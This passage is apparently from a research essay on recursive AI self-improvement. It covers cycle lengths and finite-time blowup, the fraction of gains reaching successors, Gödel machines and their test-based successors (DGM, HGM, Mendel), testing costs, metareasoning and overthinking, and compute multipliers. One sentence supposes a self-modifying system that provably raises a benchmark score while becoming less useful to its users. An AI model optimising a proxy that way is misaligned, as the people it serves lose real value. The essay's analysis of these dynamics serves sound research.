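In both of Davidson's sums, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Hardly anyone thinks this would happen, but if a process is heading that way, its growth becomes far more extreme before some limit stops it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether a process is heading that way depends on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. Here, that is the length of an improvement cycle.

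Economic models of self-improvement usually treat growth as continuous. Suppose a capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. In a continuous model it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose the gain arrives only once a year, when a successor is ready, so that each successor adds A² to the capability of the last one. The yearly values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

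This is much faster than exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor every year. But the value is always finite, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. The same is true for any fixed cycle length, and for cycles that shrink but never fall below some minimum.

Ord proves that growth in steps becomes infinite within a finite time if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains therefore cannot make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

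Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months. The table gives the total months needed for 10, 100 and 1,000 cycles under different rules.

| Length of each cycle | 10 cycles | 100 cycles | 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time (12, 6, 3, 1.5, …) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 months divided by the cycle's number (12, 6, 4, 3, …) | 35 | 62 | 90 |
| Halves each time, but never below 1 month | 29 | 119 | 1,019 |

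In the first row, infinitely many cycles would finish by the end of month 24, so capability would become infinite by then even if each cycle added only one unit. The cycles in the second row also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so no finite gain per cycle, however large, would make capability infinite in a finite time.

Davidson's argument satisfies the Zeno condition only because it assumes the laboratory can keep halving its retraining time. Ten halvings would reduce a 100-day run to 2.3 hours, so each of the illustrative run's 5 million steps would have to take less than two thousandths of a second. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Some feedback loops, such as an agent improving its own scaffold, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Improving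 pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

If the length of a cycle does reach a minimum, Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential at the speed of human research, speed up as automation shortens the cycles, and become exponential again, at a higher rate, once the cycles stop getting shorter. It would then level off as the system approaches some ceiling.

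A minimum cycle length can still allow very fast growth. If each one-month cycle doubled a system's capability, the system would be 4,096 times as capable after a year. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, as in Ord's example of a monthly growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. Distinguishing these kinds of growth requires measuring the cycles, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long theirs take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

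### How much reaches the successor

A short cycle is of little use if most of an improvement gets lost before it reaches the next system. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the AI and the laboratory around it as one system and follows what happens to a small gain in research ability. The gain makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The balance between these effects is

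R = χ × a / σ.

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research if nothing gets lost, and σ is the rate at which research becomes harder as capability rises. χ, which Burtsev calls the "operational closure", is the fraction of the potential gain that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades away if R is below 1.

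Suppose a/σ is 1.5. If half the gain reaches the successor, R is 0.75 and the process dies down. If 80% does, R is 1.2 and the process amplifies itself. A training method that works on small networks but fails in the full run would lower χ. People can stay involved without lowering χ, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

The formula for R does not include the length of a cycle, so slower retraining alone cannot turn a self-amplifying process into a fading one. It does limit how fast a gain can grow, because however fast the research, the gain grows by at most a factor of R per cycle. Burtsev assumes a cycle of half a year, so with R = 1.5 a gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, per year.

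His equation for the growth rate λ of a small gain shows when this limit matters:

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ).

The length of the cycle is τ and the current pace of progress is v, so vσ is the rate at which research gets harder. When vσ is 0.1 per year and R is 1.5, the gain grows by 5.1% a year with no delay and by 4.8% with a half-year cycle. If research were a hundred times faster, the gain would grow 148-fold in a year with no delay, but only about twofold with a half-year cycle. This matches Davidson's finding that retraining matters most when progress would otherwise be very fast.

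In Burtsev's simulations, the time from AGI to a far more capable "superintelligence" falls from 72 years without feedback to about 12 years with moderate feedback and less than half a year with very strong feedback. He took the overall timescale from surveys of experts, but these times are not forecasts, because he had no direct measurements of a, σ or χ and chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. In all the simulations, R eventually falls below 1 because research gets harder as the system approaches the limit of its current methods. A new architecture could raise that limit and start another period of amplification.

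Improvements can also pass from one laboratory to another. If three laboratories each have an R of 0.6, a gain would fade within any one of them. But if each also receives a contribution of 0.3 from each of the other two, the combined R is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, and a gain could keep growing as it circulates among them.

### Deliberate delays

Anthropic has begun to lengthen its cycles deliberately. Global News reports that from November 2026 the company will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies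 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Even if the rest of the cycle took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The effect is smaller in Burtsev's example, where cycles are longer. Adding 14 days to a half-year cycle lowers the most a gain could multiply in a year from 2.25 times to 2.12 times, and adding 90 days lowers it to 1.72 times. A two-week wait therefore changes little when a cycle takes months, but it would double the length of a two-week cycle.

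## Proving or testing that a change is an improvement

A system that has rewritten part of itself or trained a successor has to decide whether to keep the result. It could try to prove that the change is an improvement, or it could run the changed version on some tasks and count how many it solves. A proof would settle the question before the system took any risk, but finding one can take an enormous amount of compute. A test always gives an answer, but only an estimate, and a more accurate estimate takes more compute.

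### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world and may perform poorly, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The program's utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its limited lifetime.

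1. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever they know about the environment, the way to calculate utility, and the full text of the initial program. (The recursion theorem shows that a program can contain its own text.)
2. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs.
3. It looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search.
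4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

The third step accounts for the time that further search would take. Suppose a machine with 1,000 hours left earns one unit of reward per hour. It could make a rewrite that deletes the searcher and uses the freed time to earn 1.1 units per hour, or 1,100 in total. If the searcher would find a program that earns 1.2 units per hour after another 200 hours, waiting would bring 200 + 800 × 1.2 = 1,160 units, and the target theorem is false. If finding that program would take 600 hours, waiting would bring only 1,080 units, and the machine should make the rewrite now.

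Because the comparison includes everything the searcher might find later, Schmidhuber was able to prove that each rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the original searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that making part of the searcher twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

### Why blind search takes so long

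If each step of a proof allows b choices, there are b^n candidate proofs with n steps. With ten choices per step, there are 10^20 candidates with 20 steps. If checking one takes 1,000 operations, checking them all takes 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the illustrative model. Checking every 24-step candidate would take as much compute as eight training runs, and checking every 100-step candidate would take as much as 10^77 training runs.

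Schmidhuber's searcher improves on this by searching through programs that write proofs. It gives shorter programs more time, so it can find a very long proof early if a short program produces it. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the program instead of the length of the proof. With ten possible instructions, a program of 12 instructions gets about one part in 10^12 of the search time. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10^18 steps.

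Computer scientists often describe such methods as optimal, in a sense that ignores constants. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an extreme example. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the given problem within a stated time. It spends another tenth calculating what those time limits are for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If t is the proven time limit of any such program, the total time is at most

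5 × t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c.

Neither d nor c depends on the input. For large enough inputs, the algorithm therefore takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. It would automatically use a matrix multiplication method that no mathematician has discovered yet.

But c is roughly 40 × 2^(l+1) × l², where l is the length of the required proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text, c is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

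Schmidhuber criticizes Hutter's searcher because it can never improve itself, so its running time includes these constants every time. A Gödel machine can reduce them by rewriting its searcher. However, it has to find its first useful proof with its original searcher, and the optimality theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The machine could make the best possible decision at every moment and still never rewrite itself before its lifetime ends.

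### What Rice's and Löb's theorems rule out

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A system therefore can't sort every possible rewrite into improvements and failures. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, also conclude that improvement is undecidable in general.

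Rice's theorem does not rule out a system proving that a particular rewrite is good. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, even though no method can do this for every pair of routines. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

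Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P it can already prove. A machine therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor will act only on what it proves from the same axioms. This is a difficulty for a Gödel machine, whose successors are supposed to keep rewriting themselves by proof. But the machine may still be able to prove specific facts about a successor, such as that it computes the same results faster, or to prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable.

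Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time or memory. These theorems limit what a system can prove, but they don't show that the provable improvements are too few or too small to matter.

### Proof search in 2026

The b^n estimate assumes a search with no guidance on which step to try next. A trained model recognises promising steps, so it needs to try only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. As of late 2026, AI systems produce machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

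Suppose a model chooses a workable step 90% of the time. It would then complete a 100-step proof without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, whereas a blind search would have to cover 10^100 candidates. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, 38,000 attempts with the illustrative model take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/160,000 of the compute used to train it. A checker that catches each bad step as it occurs would greatly reduce the compute needed. Checking takes little compute, since in Hutter's analysis the compute for checking grows only with the square of the proof's length. A wrong guess wastes compute but never produces a false theorem.

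Proof search therefore takes far less compute than it seemed to need when Schmidhuber and Hutter wrote, and a self-improving system could use it now on much of its ordinary code. It could prove that a faster routine for multiplying weights and activations gives the same output as the old one, or that a new memory manager never overwrites data still in use. Changes like these improve the software that trains and runs a model.

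### Can anyone state the theorem?

It is much harder to prove that a change to a learned network will make it more useful. A proof needs a formal statement, and nobody has formally defined a good answer to a medical question or a sensible choice of research project. Hutter says that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

The network's weights and arithmetic are fully specified, but a theorem about its behaviour would have to cover an enormous range of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible 100-token prompts. A proof about all of them would have to use some regularity in the network's structure, and training isn't designed to produce regularities that a proof could use.

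Another obstacle to proof is that a change's effect depends on the environment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. They give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool would be expected to help, but its effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

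Schmidhuber answers such doubts by arguing that the axioms can include probability theory and a set of possible environments, so the machine only has to prove that a change helps on average. Researchers already prove theorems of this kind about learning methods. But someone still has to choose the set of environments and define the utility, and the value of the proof depends on those choices. If the utility were a benchmark score, a system could correctly prove that a rewrite raises the score and still become less useful to the people it works for.

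For learned behaviour, proving that a change is an improvement mostly means testing it. For example, it is easy to formalise the claim that a new version of a network solves more of a given list of 1,000 tasks than the old one, and the obvious way to prove it is to run both versions on the list. Schmidhuber's machine allows for this, because it can read part of its own memory and add what it finds as a theorem. He notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

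### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a simple scaffold with two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or replace only whole files. Each iteration has these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
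2. Another model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

Under the selection formula, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has nine working offspring is about as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20% and has none. The archive proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those two.

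Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real problems in Python projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had learned to edit passages instead of whole files, make several attempts at a task, and choose the best one. Many of these gains carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks in the scaffold developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold.

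The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so giving all 80 new agents that test would have cost $28,000, more than the entire run. The researchers kept costs down by testing in stages. Every agent attempted 10 tasks, those that could still edit code attempted another 50, and only the most promising attempted 200 in all. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks, with a cheaper model, cost $5.

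The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is evidence that testing can support a real but limited form of self-improvement. A version in which the original agent made all the changes, instead of its modified descendants, improved at first and then slowed down. But people wrote the DGM's rules for managing the archive and choosing parents, and the system's design relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will be better at improving itself.

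### Getting more from each test

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption is weak. On SWE-bench, the scores the DGM used to choose parents had a correlation of only 0.29 with the best result among an agent's descendants. The paper's own system, HGM, judges an agent by how its descendants have done so far, which raised the correlation to 0.78.

The HGM also separates testing from the creation of new agents. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, while the HGM tests one agent on one task at a time. The HGM can therefore drop an agent that keeps failing and return to an older one that looks better. To choose an agent, it draws a plausible success rate at random for each one, based on that agent's record, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance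 of being picked.

With a limit of 800 task attempts each, the two systems compared as follows.

| | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, share of 60 tasks solved | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench, processor-hours | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot, share of tasks solved | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Polyglot, processor-hours | 2,385 | 347 |

The HGM used 58% fewer processor-hours on SWE-bench and 85% fewer on Polyglot. Both systems had the same number of attempts, so the reduction came from starting a new job as soon as a processor became free. The figures don't show that the language models did less calculation. In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

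Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each agent's prospects could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs takes no time and that the system can repeat tests as often as it likes. These assumptions remove the computing demands that make the original machine impractical.

The Mendel Gödel Machine gets more information out of tests it has already run. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its own records on two tasks to find a shared weakness, or compare its record on one task with an unrelated agent's record on the same task. Earlier systems based each change on a single failure. After 200 attempts and 24 changes, the Mendel machine had raised a model's SWE-bench score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the HGM reached 73.3%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, against 77.9%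 for the HGM. The runs took 40 to 96 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. At full speed, these processors would perform at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 96 hours, one part in 40,000 of the illustrative training run.

The model in these tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses about 3 billion weights per token. The improved scaffold also raised the score of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion, from 45% to 75% on the same tasks. A laboratory could therefore do most of its testing with a small model and use the result in a large one, at least for changes to the scaffold.

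Other systems from 2026 change more of the process. People wrote the DGM's instructions for suggesting improvements, while *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite those instructions too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improves the evaluators along with the agents, so it can work on tasks that have no fixed benchmark, such as writing papers. It changes the scoring rule only between periods of the search. According to Lu, a system called Dream-RSI tests exploration strategies in simulations built from records of past discoveries before using the strategies for real.

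### The testing bill

The compute needed for testing is

candidates × tasks per candidate × compute per task.

If the illustrative model uses a million tokens on a task, each attempt takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Testing 80 candidates on 60 tasks each then takes about 10^22 FLOP, or 1/12,500 of the compute used in the training run. However, a test with only 60 tasks can detect only large gains.

If an agent solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on 60 of them will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points through luck, and the difference between two such agents' scores by about 9 points. On SWE-bench, the HGM led the DGM by two tasks out of 60, and the Mendel machine led the HGM by three. Both leads could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense of these experiments limited how many times they could repeat them. The DGM's 30-point rise and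 the Mendel machine's 15-point lead on Polyglot are much harder to attribute to chance.

Each agent needs about 2/d² attempts for a gain of d to be twice as large as the typical error in the difference. A gain of 10 points (d = 0.1) takes 200 attempts per agent and a gain of 5 points takes 800, so halving the gain quadruples the attempts needed. Even with that many attempts, the test would miss a real gain of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many attempts.

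The table applies the basic formula to 80 candidates. A task that takes a skilled person several days might use far more than a million tokens, so the last column assumes 100 million.

| Gain to detect | Attempts per candidate | Share of training run, 1 million tokens per task | Share of training run, 100 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 5 points | 800 | 0.1% | 11% |
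| 2.5 points | 3,200 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 3% | 270% |

Small gains matter because they can add up. A hundred successive improvements of 0.5% would make a system about 65% better. But a system that can't distinguish gains this small from noise will keep some harmful changes and discard some useful ones.

Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that one of them looks good by luck. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 50% and each attempted 60 tasks, the best score among them would typically be about 65%. A system that kept the winner would record a gain of about 15 points, even though that agent was no better than the others. Testing the winner again on new tasks exposes the mistake, and takes little compute because only one agent needs the extra tests.

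Several methods reduce the number of attempts needed to test a change. If two agents attempt the same tasks and get different results on only a tenth of them, comparing them task by task takes about a fifth as many attempts as comparing scores from separate sets of tasks. Giving partial credit can reveal progress that pass-or-fail scoring would hide. Ending tests of weak candidates early, as the DGM and HGM do, saves the most attempts when nearly all changes fail.

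Extra chips also can't always shorten tests that use long tasks. A laboratory can run thousands of three-day tasks in parallel, but it still has to wait three days for the results. If it tests in three stages, one after another, it waits nine days. The DGM created its 80 agents two at a time, so with three-day tasks and a single stage of testing, its 40 rounds would have taken 120 days. Testing could therefore set the minimum length of an improvement cycle, even for changes that need no retraining.

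Whether testing takes a growing share of compute depends on how the tests change as the system improves. With the same number of candidates, attempts and tokens, doubling the model's weights doubles the compute for testing. Training compute goes up fourfold, so testing takes a smaller share. But if each doubling also halves the typical improvement and doubles the tokens each task needs, testing takes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 times as much compute, because detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many attempts. Testing compute then quadruples relative to training compute. If it started at 0.1% of training compute, it would exceed training compute after five doublings. A system could avoid this by making fewer but larger changes, by testing several small changes together, or by finding measurements that predict success on long tasks without running them.

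## When the cost of reflection is worth paying

An AI system can always test a change again or think about a question for longer. Deciding how much to think, and about what, is called metareasoning. In 1968 I. J. Good, who also wrote about the intelligence explosion, proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one was likely to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and applied it to a program that played the board game Othello.

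### The value of a computation

In Russell and Wefald's theory, the value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision that follows, minus its cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which also includes any later computations that the first one leads to. An ideal agent keeps performing the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, and then acts.

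In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5 and has a one in eight chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with an even chance. An empty hole is worth nothing, and not digging is worth 1. Without more information, the robot should dig for silver, which brings 1.5 on average. A perfect test for silver raises this to 2, because the robot finds silver half the time and gets 1 otherwise. The robot should therefore pay up to 0.5 for the test.

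If the robot already knew the silver was there, a test for copper would be worth nothing, since no result could change its choice. The value of a computation can be calculated the same way, so a system gains nothing from inspecting one of its layers if it would make the same change whatever it found.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs before acting is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing what lies at all three sites would raise the robot's average payoff from 1.5 to about 2.6, so if each computation cost 0.01, the robot should perform at most about 110 on average.

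In a single case, however, an ideal agent may use more compute on a decision than the decision is worth. The results of two computations can contradict each other and leave the agent as unsure as it was before. It can't recover the compute it has used, so it has as much reason to run another computation as it did at the start.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

Working out these values also takes compute. Suppose the robot has five hours, the test for silver takes three, and the tests for gold and copper take two each. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan gains an average of about 2.3. The plan is easy to find with three sites, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even if the agent can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. They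 also show that choosing tests to identify the state of the world can be PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

Another of their problems is closer to running a laboratory. A newspaper company has a few hours each night to compute better delivery routes for three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour will save in each city. Finding the best way to divide the hours is NP-complete. The problem is hard because the first hours spent on a city may save nothing. Five hours save at most 2.5 units, but six hours save 4 if the company spends them all on the third city. If each hour spent on a city saved less than the hour before, the company could find the best division quickly.

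This result matters less in practice because a laboratory's main difficulty is that it doesn't know the returns on its projects. If it did, a standard method could divide 1,000 blocks of time among 100 projects in about 10^8 operations. The illustrative model uses 20,000 times as many to process one token.

A deeper objection is that the agent also has to decide how much compute to use on metareasoning, then how much to use on that decision, and so on. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this as an infinite regress of problems that take more and more compute. Whether the regress is harmful depends on how much compute each level takes relative to the one below. If each level takes a tenth as much, all the levels above the first add only about 11% to the total. If each takes twice as much, ten levels take about 1,000 times as much compute as the first alone. Optimal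 metareasoning tends to take more compute than the reasoning it controls, so an agent has to stop at some level.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the solution is to optimise the agent's program instead of each decision. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. Its designer, or a training process, can do the metareasoning in advance and give the agent a rule that takes little compute to follow, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but the agent doesn't have to justify it again for every move.

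One rule for deciding whether to keep thinking is to assume that only one more computation is possible, and do it if the expected benefit justifies the compute. This rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes several results to change a decision. But Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following it would keep thinking, an ideal agent would too. The rules they designed to look further ahead beat the usual methods of guiding a search in the game of Go. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) finds that, although perfect metareasoning is intractable, doing some can be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly.

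A network could learn a rule of this kind and apply it to its own activations. For the illustrative model, applying a simple rule that gives a weight to each of the 25,000 numbers in the residual stream takes 50,000 FLOP, one forty-millionth of the compute for a token. The model could do this after every token with almost no extra compute, but making the rule accurate is hard.

### Thinking longer about an answer

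In the simplest form of reflection, a model criticises its own answer and writes a better one. Suppose the answer takes 1,000 tokens, the criticism 500 and the new answer another 1,000. One round then takes 2.5 times as much compute as answering once, and three rounds take 5.5 times as much. For the illustrative model, three rounds take 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^15 for answering once.

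Early results were mixed. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeats this cycle several times. It improved answers on most of their tasks but did little for mathematical reasoning. Later that year Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

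Revision can lower a model's accuracy even if it corrects a larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. Suppose it corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts with 60% of answers right gains 8 points and loses 3, while one that starts with 90% right gains 2 and loses 4.5. Better models therefore need a more reliable critic to benefit from reflection. Outside feedback helps because the model can leave right answers alone. For example, a coding agent can run tests and revise only the code that fails.

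Developers now train models to reflect before they answer. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought, in which they often check and revise their steps. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's rule to these models. Under this rule, a model should stop reasoning when no further step is worth the compute it uses. Studies from 2026 suggest that many models continue well past that point.

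In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and programming problems. To measure how accuracy changed as each model thought, they let it think to the end, cut the record of its thinking at many points, and had it answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak.

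Thinking past the point of peak accuracy was mostly wasted on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but harmful on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On MATH500, 79% of the thinking came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On GPQA-Diamond, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Most late steps changed nothing, but among those that had an effect, harmful ones became more common as the thinking went on.

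A real stopping rule would recover less than 9 points, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements and finding it requires knowing the right answers. The best stopping point also varied a great deal between attempts at the same question, so a fixed limit on thinking can't capture all of the possible gain. In an idealised comparison, deciding during each attempt when to stop did at least as well as setting a limit for each question in advance, which did at least as well as choosing between full thinking and none. The published methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of what each strategy could achieve.

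Shortening the chain of thought doesn't necessarily stop a model from abandoning a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "verbose" overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and keeps it, from "harmful" overthinking, in which it later abandons that answer. In models that reason about images, common early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average.

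Harmful overthinking was less common on multiple-choice questions (11%) than on questions with free-form answers (24%). Lucky guesses would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions, though some of those first right answers could still have been guesses that the model was right to doubt. Most of the errors that replaced right answers were mistakes of logic or misreadings of the image.

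*Know When to Stop* (2026) examines 960 attempts at competition mathematics problems by one small model. Longer attempts were correct less often, possibly only because harder problems take longer. But wrong attempts also contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct attempts of the same length. The paper proposes training models to avoid reflection that leads to wrong answers while keeping reflection that corrects errors.

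All this evidence comes from fairly small models, and leading models may be better at stopping. Still, it shows that using more compute on reflection can make a system worse as well as slower.

### Paying once and saving many times

Thinking longer about a question helps only with that question, whereas a better method helps every time the system uses it. Guan and colleagues used 70.5 billion tokens of thinking in their measurements. If a laboratory used that much compute to find a stopping rule that halved its model's thinking, it would recover the compute after the model answered questions that would otherwise have taken 141 billion tokens. At the study's average of about 8,300 tokens per question, that is 17 million questions.

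In general, suppose that finding and making a change costs C, and that the change makes compute go g times as far. If the laboratory would otherwise have used K of compute on the work affected, it now needs only K/g. The change pays for itself if

C < K × (1 − 1/g).

For a 1% gain, g is 1.01 and the bracket is 0.0099, so the change is worth slightly less than 1% of the compute it affects. If it applies to one training run of the illustrative model, the laboratory can use up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to find it, enough to process 600 billion tokens. This limit is ten times higher if the change applies to ten runs, but the limit for each search falls by a factor of ten if only one search in ten succeeds.

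The same rule shows how useful self-inspection has to be. Training and labelling a catalogue of a million features for each layer of the illustrative model takes about 1.6% of the compute of a training run. The catalogue would save as much compute as it took if it led to a change that made the next run 1.6% more efficient. A catalogue with a billion features per layer takes as much compute as 16 training runs, so it would have to lead to changes that made, for example, the next 20 runs five times as efficient.

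Small gains can be very valuable when they apply at a large scale. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score the results, and a database keeps the best programs as starting points for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Over a year, that equals about two and a half days of the company's total compute. The rule would therefore save more compute in its first year than was used to find it, unless the search used more than that amount.

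AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up had a small overall effect. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so AI was improving the process that trains its successors.

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google, and outside companies have used it too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Doubling the speed (g = 2) saves half of the compute that the change affects.

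A compute multiplier is a software improvement that gives the same result with less compute. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown gives the example of a model that takes 100 units of compute to train. With a fourfold multiplier, it takes 25. The company can save the other 75 units or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400. By the break-even rule, the company could use up to 75 units to find the multiplier and still recover them in a single run.

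Brown also says that multipliers compound. A fourfold and a twofold multiplier together would make compute go eight times as far, and seventy gains of 1% would make it go twice as far. This holds only if the improvements remove different kinds of waste. Combining two methods that filter out the same useless training text would gain little.

Multipliers can also change the share of compute that goes to overhead. Suppose inspecting a model takes half a unit of compute and training it takes 100. If a multiplier cuts training to 25 units but doesn't affect inspection, inspection rises from 0.5% of training compute to 2%. Faster software progress could therefore raise the overhead share unless inspection methods also improve. The share stays the same if the laboratory keeps using 100 units for training and the better model is no harder to inspect.

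### A toy model of overhead

A simple growth model shows why it matters whether overhead stays a fixed share of the budget. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let S stand for the system's capability, measured by how far its software makes each FLOP go. S starts at 1, the hardware stays the same, and S grows at the proportional rate

r × S^0.2.

The exponent 0.2 matches Davidson's estimate that the pace of progress doubles every five software doublings. Five doublings multiply S by 32, and 32^0.2 is 2. If the first doubling takes one month, r is about 0.65 per month, and S becomes infinite after 7.7 months, as in the earlier calculation without retraining.

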